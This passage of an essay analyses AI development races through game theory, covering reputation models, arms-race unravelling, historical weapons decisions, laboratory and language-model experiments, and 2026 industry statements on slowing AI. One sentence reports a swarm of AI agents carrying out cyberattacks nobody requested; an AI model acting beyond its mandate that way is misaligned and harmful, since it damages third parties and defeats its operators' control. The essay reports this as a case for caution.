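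Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", meaning it gains from a price war and always fights. An ordinary, "weak" monopolist loses money by fighting. But if it ever shares a market, everyone learns that it is weak and all later competitors enter, so it may fight to keep them unsure whether it is strong.

We can work out how much doubt this takes by starting from the last town. Let p be the competitors' probability that the monopolist is strong. Only a strong monopolist fights in the last town, so entering is worth b − p and the competitor stays out if p is above b. In the town before, if p is below b, a weak monopolist fights just often enough that a fight would raise p to b. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then p/b. The competitor stays out if p/b is above b, or equivalently if p is above b². Each earlier town adds another factor of b,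 so a competitor with n towns left, including its own, stays out if p is above bⁿ.

If b is 1/2, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong is enough to keep competitors out while ten or more towns remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1024. In a chain of 100 towns, the first 91 competitors stay out, so the monopolist doesn't have to fight any of them.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached the same conclusion from a different doubt. In their model, the incumbent always loses money when it fights, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this chance shrinks towards zero, fights become extremely rare, but the threat of one still keeps competitors out. They give the example of ocean shipping, where government inquiries early in the twentieth century found that established lines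 used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines were trying to deter later entrants.

A reputation for toughness deters competitors from entering here because a competitor that stays out is safe. It gets 0, which is better than the b − 1 it would get from a price war.

### A small chance of a cooperator

Irrational types can also make players cooperate. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players, Row and Col, in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In each round, both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is above 1, and the cooperator gets b, which is now below 0. Backward induction again gives a bleak result, with both players defecting in every round, but people in laboratory games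 often cooperate for a while.

Now suppose Col thinks there is a small probability δ that Row always plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Col's previous move. If a rational Row ever does anything else, Col learns that Row is rational, and both defect from then on. A rational Row therefore imitates tit for tat until near the end, and Col does well by cooperating in return.

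Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit, which depends on δ but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that another one improves on for at least one of them without hurting the other, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. For a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 73 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 927. The limit is a loose one. At δ = 1 the formula gives 10 rounds, although Col would then defect only in the last.

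The kind of irrationality matters as much as the amount. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any outcome from such games by choosing the right small doubt, and they noted that game theory doesn't help with that choice. The same objection applies to Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, because it allows only one kind of crazy rival.

We can extend their model with a type that stops on the first day regardless of what it expects its rival to do. A firm that stops at once beside this new type does as well as in a joint stop, so the joint-stop threshold applies again. In the main example, if the chance of meeting the new type is above about 8.7%, a rational firm would rather stop at once than wait for proof, even if every other rival is crazy. Endless racing would then no longer be an equilibrium.

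The race result is less fragile than the chain-store result in another way. In the main example, a firm must think its rival is more than 91% likely to be crazy before racing becomes the only equilibrium, while the chain-store result rests on a one-in-a-thousand chance that matters more as the game gets longer.

### Outlasting a rival that may never yield

The chain-store monopolist has a reputation to protect, but each competitor plays only once. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single competitor that can enter repeatedly and may itself be a strong type that always enters. Either player, if weak, then has a reason to bluff, and the contest becomes a long game of chicken.

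For a = 2 and b = 1/2, suppose each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is strong. Kreps and Wilson's formulas for a continuous version of the game give a 68% chance that the competitor backs down immediately. If it doesn't, both sides keep fighting, and each becomes more confident that the other is strong. By the time 90% of the game has passed, any weak player has given in.

Firms in a shrinking market can face a similar contest. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, modelled two firms that know their own costs but not each other's, and choose only when to leave. A firm with high costs tends to leave early, so the longer both stay, the lower each firm thinks its rival's costs probably are, and the more pessimistic it grows about outlasting that rival. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, adapted the model to study US cinemas facing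 falling demand.

A rival's silence can make a firm more pessimistic in the technology race, as it can in a shrinking market. Pessimism encourages a firm to leave a shrinking market, because leaving ends its losses, but it encourages a firm in the race to continue.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, models bargaining in which each side may be a stubborn type that always insists on a fixed share. Rational bargainers imitate that type until one of them gives in.

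The "madman" strategy, in which a leader tries to seem irrational so that opponents will back down, relies on the same reasoning. The best-known example is US President Richard Nixon. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. Kreps and Wilson quote a business version from the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought that fear of "irrational or avowedly rapacious action" might be what keeps newcomers out of a market.

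A rational firm in Fudenberg and Koh's race would only hurt itself by convincing its rival that it is crazy. If the rival thinks the firm is rational, the two may be able to stop together, which is worth 10 to each in the main example. If the rival is convinced that the firm is crazy, it will race until it has proof that the firm has stopped. The firm's best option is then to stop first and wait for the news to reach its rival, which is worth 3.24 even if the firm is certain that its rival is rational.

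### When would seeming crazy pay in a technology race?

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a firm facing a crazy rival always does better by racing (V_R) than by stopping alone (V_S(0)), because the hazard λ is the same either way and stopping gives up profit growth of α.

An online appendix to the paper lets the hazard depend on how many firms are still racing. It assumes that every firm is rational and sees at once when another stops. The ceiling on the race is then the point where the gain from progress no longer exceeds the hazard with a single racer. Fudenberg and Koh don't add crazy types to this version, but their formulas are easy to extend. The derivation below is based on their model but is not one of their results.

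Let the hazard be λ₂ while both firms race and λ₁ while only one does. Racing forever beside a crazy rival is then worth 1/(r + λ₂ − α + β), and stopping alone is worth 1/(r + λ₁ + β). Stopping is better when its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

λ₂ − λ₁ > α.

A firm should leave the race to a crazy rival if leaving reduces the hazard by more than the growth in profit it gives up.

Seeming crazy is profitable only if a firm also wants to keep racing after its rival has given way, which requires α to be above λ₁. These two comparisons determine which game the firms are playing. The table uses the earlier values r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and assumes that each firm either stops now or races forever.

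| λ₂ | λ₁ | Both stop | Race against a stopper | Both race | Stop alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.18 | 0.74 | Assurance game |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 10 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.35 | 0.74 | None: stopping is always best |
| 3 | 0.45 | 10 | 20 | 0.35 | 1.25 | Chicken |

A firm benefits from seeming crazy only when the race is a game of chicken, where α lies between λ₁ and λ₂ − λ₁. This requires λ₂ to be more than twice λ₁, so the second racer must more than double the danger, perhaps because close competition makes both firms cut corners on safety. If each firm only added its own independent risk of disaster, two racers would be exactly twice as dangerous as one, and the race could never be a game of chicken.

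Bluffing is hard even in chicken. With the numbers in the last row, a firm gives way only if it thinks its rival is at least 92% likely to keep racing, because it would gain so much by racing alone. Even a successful bluff doesn't make anybody safe, because the firm still racing faces a hazard of 0.45 a year. Disaster then comes after 2.2 years on average instead of four months.

Economists call aggressive acts strategic complements if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes aggression less attractive. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that in a simple bargaining game the acts are complements if conflict does little harm to the two sides and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise they are substitutes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is a complement even though conflict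 ends in disaster. The prospect of great harm makes a side back down only if backing down helps it avoid that harm, and a firm that stops alone doesn't avoid the disaster.

### Fear of the other side's fear

A player may also attack because it expects its opponent to attack out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined an armed homeowner confronting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

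The political scientist Robert Jervis studied a slower version between states, known as the security dilemma. Weapons that one state buys for its own defence make its neighbours less safe, so they buy weapons too, and everybody ends up worse off. In 1978 Jervis described this as a stag hunt, or assurance game, which has an equilibrium where nobody arms. Why wouldn't rational states settle on it? Jervis thought that these spirals happen partly because "the actors do not understand" the theory that explains them.

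*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that states can all arm even when they understand the situation perfectly. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each has a private cost of building, c, which can include political and moral costs as well as money. If only one government builds, it gains a small advantage μ and the other loses d.

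| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | μ − c |
| Don't build | −d | 0 |

Every possible cost of building is below d, so any government prefers to build if it is sure that its rival will. A government whose cost is below μ builds no matter what it expects its rival to do. Such governments may be very rare. All the others want to stay unarmed if their rival does.

### How a small doubt spreads

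A government that thinks its rival will build with probability q gains by building if its own cost is below (1 − q)μ + qd. For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with d = 12 and μ = 0.1.

1. Governments with costs below 0.1 always build. They make up 1% of the possible types.
2. Every other government knows that its rival will build with a probability of at least 1%. Building is then worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.219, which is 2.2% of types.
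3. Everyone can work this out too, so the chance that a rival builds is at least 2.2%. This raises the cut-off to 0.361, or 3.6% of types.

Each step gives a slightly less aggressive group a reason to build, and the process continues until nobody is left out.

| Step of reasoning | Types that build |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 66% |
| 18 | 100% |

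In the only equilibrium, both governments build, even though there is a 98% chance that neither is the kind that always builds. This result holds for any μ above zero.

The spread of costs has to meet a requirement that Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of types with costs below c. The condition is

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

The left side is the loss a government with cost c can expect from staying unarmed if every government with a lower cost builds. The right side is its cost of building. If the condition holds, each type has a reason to build once all the more aggressive types do, so the process cannot stop partway.

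The process can stop if aggressive types are rare enough compared with peaceful ones. Suppose most costs are high, with F(c) = (c/10)², and μ is now 1, so 1% of types again build whatever happens. The second step raises the share that builds only to about 1.2%, and the process ends at 1.3%. Almost all governments then stay unarmed in one equilibrium, although an equilibrium in which they all build still exists.

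The process occurs only when types differ by small degrees. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it doesn't occur in an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which has only greedy and peaceful states. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, the peaceful ones have no reason to arm. Fudenberg and Koh's race also has just two types, which helps explain why their main example requires so much more doubt.

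The arms-race result depends on people reasoning many steps ahead. In the example above, the most peaceful governments build only after 18 steps of reasoning about what others will do. If everybody stopped after three steps, fewer than 4% of types would build. Racing to ruin requires less reasoning, because a firm with little enough trust does better by waiting, whatever it thinks a rational rival plans to do.

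### What talk can achieve

Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments exchange messages before deciding whether to arm. Economists call these messages cheap talk because they are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whether or not it plans to arm itself, so we might expect every government to claim to be peaceful and none to be believed.

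Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the messages do carry information. It divides governments into three groups by their cost of building.

- **Very tough** governments have the lowest costs. They send a friendly message and then build.
- **Fairly tough** governments have slightly higher costs. They send a hostile message.
- **Normal** governments have the highest costs. They send a friendly message and build only if they receive a hostile one.

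If one message is friendly and the other hostile, both governments build. If both are hostile, neither builds, because each government learns that the other is only fairly tough and so is willing to hold back if its rival does.

Very tough governments send a friendly message because it is the one most likely to keep their rival unarmed. Normal governments also send a friendly message, since sounding hostile would get them into more arms races. Fairly tough governments send a hostile message because they care most about matching what their rival does, and after a hostile message they know exactly what that will be.

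When the fairly tough governments identify themselves, there is no longer a group in the middle to pass fear from the very tough governments to the normal ones. With the earlier numbers and μ = 0.1, the conditions for this equilibrium give a 63% chance that neither government builds, compared with zero when they can't talk. At μ = 0.001 the chance is about 95%. Baliga and Sjöström proved that it approaches 100% as μ shrinks towards zero.

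A normal government risks trusting a friendly message from a very tough one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a limit on the German fleet that he didn't intend to respect.

This solution doesn't carry over easily to the technology race. It needs a middle group that prefers to reveal itself, but Fudenberg and Koh's model has only rational and crazy firms. A crazy firm that wanted to win would promise to stop as readily as a rational one. Talk also works best in the arms race when the most aggressive types are rare, whereas in the main example of the technology race, stopping becomes impossible only when a firm thinks its rival is very likely to be crazy.

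### Doubts about doubts

In the arms race, most governments build because of what they think their rival fears. Early reputation models show that such beliefs about beliefs can change how players act even when neither doubts that the other is rational. Kreps and colleagues consider a case in which Col knows that Row is rational, but Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row still imitates tit for tat in the hope of fooling Col, and Col pretends to be fooled because it benefits from cooperation. The result holds even if Row knows that Col knows, as long as Col isn't sure that Row knows.

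In the race model, both firms know the single prior, p, so neither is unsure what the other believes. We can change this assumption to see whether doubts about doubts could cause a race to ruin on their own. Suppose firm A is certain that B is rational but knows that B thinks A is almost certainly crazy.

B will then race until it hears that A has stopped. Knowing this, A can either race forever, which is worth 1.18 in the main example, or stop first, which is worth 3.24 if news takes two years on average. A therefore stops immediately, and B stops when it finds out, whatever it believed about A before. The governments in the arms race don't have this option, because they choose at the same time and neither can show the other what it has done.

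B's mistaken belief about A is still harmful. At a hazard of 1 a year, there is a two in three chance that disaster comes before the news. If the news took more than 15 years on average, A would do better to race too, and B's doubt alone would be enough to make both firms race until disaster.

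## Is there evidence that such doubts drive real races?

There is evidence for parts of Fudenberg and Koh's mechanism, but no known race clearly shows all of it. Leaders have raced because they expected a rival to carry on regardless, and people in experiments have feared hostility that wasn't there. But the mechanism also requires leaders to be willing to stop if the rival does. In most real cases, they had other reasons to race or never had to say what they would do if the rival stopped.

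It also matters what leaders doubt. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a paper on the game theory of conflict, uses "mistrust" for uncertainty about things like an adversary's aims or strength, and "misperception" for an imperfect view of its actions. In the technology race, doubt about the rival's type is a form of mistrust, while slow news of a stop can cause misperception. A mistrustful leader may fear that a rival wants to dominate the world, that it will break its promises, or that nothing will ever make it stop. Only the last fear is the suspicion that the rival is crazy, because an aggressive or dishonest rival might still stop once the danger was great enough.

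### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the US had to decide whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against it. Six of the eight members present thought the US should never build the weapon, whatever the Soviets did. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Soviets from making their own, and that the US could answer a Soviet one with its existing atomic bombs.

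The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the US to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought the US could probably detect another country's test, even without inspections. Their proposal is close to the strategy in which each side holds back, watches the other and responds only to a breach.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, disagreed. He wrote to President Truman in November that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon for moral reasons. This was the closest anyone in the debate came to calling the rival crazy, because it means no American example could move the Soviets. Strauss objected to renouncing the weapon unilaterally, so his letter doesn't show what he would have wanted if both sides could have given it up.

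Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. By one official's account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and concluded that the US had no choice. He seems to have assumed that the Russians would build it if they could.

He may have been right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs (1990) that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as a sign of stupidity or weakness. If Sakharov was right, restraint would not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

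The stakes also differ from those in *Racing to Ruin*. People feared the use of hydrogen bombs, not a disaster during their development, so a country that fell behind had a reason to catch up unrelated to any shared tripwire. Stopping wasn't final either. The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the US could have waited at little risk, because it could have caught up after detecting a Soviet test. If so, stopping in vain would have done the US much less harm than it does in the model.

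### The German bomb

People who feared a German atomic bomb worried mainly about whether Germany could build one and what Hitler would do with it. In a 1940 memorandum, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that no shelter would protect against such a bomb, and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with one. Britain and Germany were already at war, and nobody proposed that both should hold back, so the question of whether Hitler was rational enough to do so never came up.

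This case does provide a rare record of what one side did when it learned that the other had stopped. In 1942, Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb for use in the war. The Allies had no firm evidence of this until more than two years later, in late 1944, when an intelligence mission examined a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

In an assurance game, that news should have ended the race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned of it, but the project continued. Doubt about Germany was no longer driving it. The US was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

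For a short time in 1942, the project also faced a danger much like the one in the model. Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone no matter who caused it. According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton told her in a 1959 interview that he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than run that risk. If he meant it, he would have stopped even if Germany had kept going, though a German bomb would have carried the same danger. Further calculations showed that ignition was practically impossible, so he never had to choose.

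### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the US would give up biological weapons. According to the political scientist Jonathan Tucker in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), the government had come to see little military use for them. The US already had nuclear weapons, and cheap biological ones might mostly help weaker countries. Stopping therefore looked like the best choice for the US whatever the Soviet Union did.

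The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it until 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was ending its own programme. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, 22 years after the announcement, when he visited the American sites and found no weapons programme.

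The doubt here was about American honesty. The American announcement of 1969 was true, but Moscow had no way to tell it from a false one. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this problem, because it assumes that news of a stop is always true and can only be delayed. The US may have made the doubt worse. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in 2000 that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret biological programme.

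There is also a less sympathetic explanation. Soviet biologists wanted money for modern research, and some officials may have liked the idea of being the only country with these weapons. A country with those motives would have continued even if it had believed Nixon. Soviet behaviour fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it how much the disbelief mattered.

All of this historical evidence has the same weakness. "The other side will never stop" is a convenient argument for somebody who wants to build a weapon anyway, so finding it in a letter to a president doesn't prove that it was the writer's reason for wanting the weapon.

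### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the payoffs and so rule out some of these other motives. In Abbink and de Haan (2014), *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either can "deactivate" the other, who loses everything earned so far and can earn much less from then on. The victim also can't strike back, so a player who expects an attack has a reason to attack first.

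Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game, which let them separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. Mistaken suspicion of this kind would do the most harm in a technology race too. Abbink and de Haan also found that mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility.

In a related game, from Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game*, people could pay to attack another player, although they would have earned more by staying passive. Under some conditions they attacked anyway, to protect what they had left. A threat alone could be enough to make them attack, even when it was unreasonable to expect the other player to carry it out.

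In both games, a player who strikes first removes the threat, whereas a firm that keeps racing avoids falling behind but is no safer from the disaster. People might therefore be less willing to race out of fear than to strike out of fear, but neither experiment tests this.

Conflict can also occur in laboratory experiments for reasons that have little to do with the players' character. Abbink, Dong and Huang, who had already studied escalation in *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019), examined a rising power and a declining one in *Preventive Wars* (2022). The rising power makes an offer in each of two stages, and the declining power accepts it or fights. Between the stages, the odds of winning a war shift towards the rising power. Preventive wars were rarer when this shift was smaller or the rising power could commit itself in advance. Communication and repeated play also made them less likely.

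People also bring their own guesses about irrational types into the laboratory. In 1988, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested a reputation model like Kreps and Wilson's. Lenders decided whether to trust a borrower who usually gained by not repaying, but who had a known chance of being a type that preferred to repay. Play fitted the theory fairly well, assuming the lenders believed that about 17% of the borrowers with a reason to cheat would repay anyway.

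Camerer and Weigelt called this a "homemade" prior, because nothing in the instructions suggested it. If firms likewise believed that 17% of the rivals they thought likely to be crazy would stop anyway, a joint stop would be possible in the main example of the race, where only 8.7% is needed. But the first-strike players expected more hostility than there was. The experiments therefore show that people's private doubts can matter a great deal, but not whether those doubts would help or hinder a joint stop in a technology race.

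### A race with people and language models

The experiment most like an AI race is in Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues' *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with people who played the same game in an earlier study by Domingos and Han. In the game, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

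The company that is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that tie split it. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including what it earned along the way. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Pham and colleagues compared 340 records of human play with 60 from each of seven models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The analysis identified eleven patterns of play. People showed all of them and most models only a few, though about half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none. So a person entering such a race has good reason to be unsure what kind of rival they will meet.

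The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice. In a statistical model with five factors, it accounted for 48% of their total influence. People also chose unsafe development more often after falling behind. This behavior is consistent with wanting to be safe only when others are, but it is equally consistent with retaliating or trying to catch up.

The game can't separate these motives, because its payoffs don't make it an assurance game. Suppose a nine-round race is at the highest level of risk and the rival always chooses safety. A player who also always chooses safety earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice earns 10.4 from the rounds and wins the whole prize, but has a 10% chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is about 99. Proof that the rival will choose safety would therefore make a self-interested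 player less cautious. The setback also affects only the winner, so a reckless rival doesn't endanger anyone else.

People didn't respond to danger as the theory predicted, either. An evolutionary model predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% to about 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's choices between the two risk levels. If real decision-makers are that insensitive to risk, thresholds like those in *Racing to Ruin* may be much less sharp in practice.

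The results for language models call for even more caution, because a model can make choices that look strategic while losing track of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

### Who would never stop?

A rational firm can behave like the crazy type. In the stationary version of the race, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too if the hazard, λ, is at least as high as the growth in profit from its own progress, α. If it believes λ is lower than α, it will carry on. In the main example, α is 0.5 and λ is 1 a year. A firm that believed λ was 0.45 would value racing alone at 20 and stopping at 10, so it would never stop, even though it would expect a disaster within about two years.

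A leader who agrees about the hazard but doesn't much mind the disaster behaves the same way. Suppose this leader would lose only a fraction k of what the firm is worth to them, perhaps because they expect to survive the disaster or think something valuable would come after it. Their expected loss from racing is then kλ instead of λ. With λ = 1 and α = 0.5, a leader who would lose less than half of the firm's worth to them will keep racing.

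The number of honest firms that would look crazy depends on how close the hazard is to the gain from progress. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of three of the median.

| Middle estimate of the hazard | Firms whose estimate is below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 a year | 26% |
| 0.51 a year | 49% |

In the first row, a firm that holds the middle estimate has a 74% chance of facing a rival that would stop once it saw the firm stop. If news of a stop takes two years to arrive, the firm needs only a 17.4% chance to prefer stopping first to racing forever. In the second row, the chance is 51%. With the earlier value of β = 0.01, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.51 would never stop first, because even with instant news it would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would follow. Sincere disagreement about the risk could do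 as much harm here as a real fear that the rival is irrational.

This is most likely to happen early on. If the hazard rises gradually, it will at first exceed the gain from progress by only a little, and honest people will then be most divided over whether it exceeds the gain at all.

A rival with a low estimate of the hazard may still stop eventually if the hazard keeps rising. In the earlier contest for market share, both firms would stop at a technology level of 3.5. Suppose one firm stops there, but the other thinks the hazard is only a third as high and continues alone until about 5.0. If the first firm's estimate is right, the chance of a disaster in that extra year and a half is about 80%. A rational rival that stops late could therefore be almost as bad as one that never stops.

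### What leaders said in 2026

After the remarks at Davos, people in AI companies talked openly about slowing down, though they gave several reasons for not doing it alone. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Any of the explanations for racing could account for that pressure. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

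In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, without halting development, first in democratic countries and then, "to the extent this is possible", in cooperation with authoritarian ones.

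The other large AI companies agreed within nine hours, Berkowitz reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Murphy (2026) reported Musk's support in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The head of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days before.

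None of these companies called another irrational. Amodei worried about China's intentions. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and his view that slowing down globally would require China's cooperation. He also wanted the US to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

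China's foreign ministry replied that all parties should work together on AI, and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It didn't say whether China would slow down if the US did. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, sums up Beijing's view of the plan. The offer of mutual restraint came with a request to hold China back. Beijing could read that as a sincere offer from a worried rival, or as a way to win, much as Soviet officials had read Nixon's announcement.

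President Trump answered that the US was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins." If he meant that literally, he was describing a race for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. A country in such a race would keep going even if it knew that its rival had stopped. His government has still left room for some cooperation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

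In that second essay, from November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he valued its benefits, and he believed it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So his main reason for continuing is a judgement about the hazard, which he could hold even if he trusted every rival completely. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported that in December he nevertheless called for a pause, provided it was global and verifiable and included China. These statements leave it unclear whether he would want to stop now if everybody else did, or only accept it.

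Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop is clearest among people outside the companies. The US Treasury official who said that the Chinese wouldn't pause stated it as a fact, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project treats it as something to find out. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) proposes that the US pause first, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate. The US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, only if a deal failed and China seemed determined to race "come what may". The proposal is therefore to stop first with an option to restart if China appears to be almost exactly the crazy type.

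If China refused an AI deal, that wouldn't prove it was irrational. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A rational government could reject that deal and accept a fairer one.

### Should public support for a slowdown raise trust?

A public endorsement of a slowdown should raise trust a little, but much less than one might expect from the list of names. By Bayes' rule, a statement is evidence that a firm is willing to stop only insofar as willing firms are more likely to make it than unwilling ones. Suppose 95% of willing firms would publicly endorse a slowdown, and so would 80% of firms that would never stop. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that a firm is willing by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who began at 50% should move to 54%.

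We would learn more from a refusal. Only 5% of willing firms would refuse, compared with 20% of unwilling ones, so someone who thought a firm was 50% likely to be willing should lower that estimate to 20% if it refused. When everyone endorses the same idea within nine hours, each endorsement is weak evidence, partly because staying silent would have looked bad.

Unwilling firms have several reasons to join a race. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A leader may like a rule that preserves its lead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. That is a fair point about priorities, but it is less relevant to whether doubts about rivals drive the race, because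 a company could sell shares and still stop developing AI if its rivals did.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested a tougher test when he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company that did so would be more convincing. But a company that didn't might be just as sincere, because in an assurance game even a sincere firm races while it expects its rivals to race. We should therefore expect firms to fail Sacks's test whether or not they would join a real slowdown.

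Promises that burden the firm making them are better evidence. Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, without waiting for other companies, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. A firm that planned to cheat would have more to lose from giving this access than from publishing an essay. Still, the commitment shows only that a firm is willing to let others watch, and a company can race while being watched.

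Weak evidence can matter if trust is already close to a threshold. In the main example, where news takes two years, a joint stop requires odds of 0.096. If the odds were 0.09, an endorsement that multiplied them by 1.2 would make a joint stop possible. Public statements can also help where trust is high enough and firms race only because each expects the others to. Schulman's hope for common knowledge fits that situation. Endorsements from four American companies do very little to reduce doubt about whether Beijing or Washington would ever stop.

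## What could restore restraint between doubtful rivals?

The remedy that needs the least trust is a conditional agreement, in which each side has to stop only if the other does. A rational firm would sign one however much it doubted its rival, as long as it could rely on the condition. The hard part is catching a rival that signs and then continues in secret.

A firm needs to trust its rival only because it loses if it stops and the rival doesn't. A conditional agreement removes that loss. A signal can raise trust, and a regulator that can halt any developer makes trust irrelevant.

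### Stopping only if the other side does

Fudenberg and Koh allow only unconditional stops. We can use their values to work out what a conditional agreement would change, although they don't derive this result themselves.

Suppose each firm can sign an agreement that stops both of them at the moment when both have signed. Until then, both go on racing. If the rival is rational and signs, each firm gets 1/r. A crazy rival never signs, and the firm then gets V_R, which is what it would have got anyway. Signing is therefore worth

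p/r + (1 − p)V_R = V_R + p(1/r − V_R).

Racing without an agreement is worth V_R, so signing is better by p(1/r − V_R). The gain is positive for any p above zero, because two firms past the ceiling always do better by stopping together than by racing forever.

In the main example, 1/r is 10 and V_R is 1.18. A firm that sees only a 1% chance that its rival is rational can expect a payoff of 1.26 from signing. If that chance is 5%, where every equilibrium of the original model is a race to ruin, the firm can expect 1.62.

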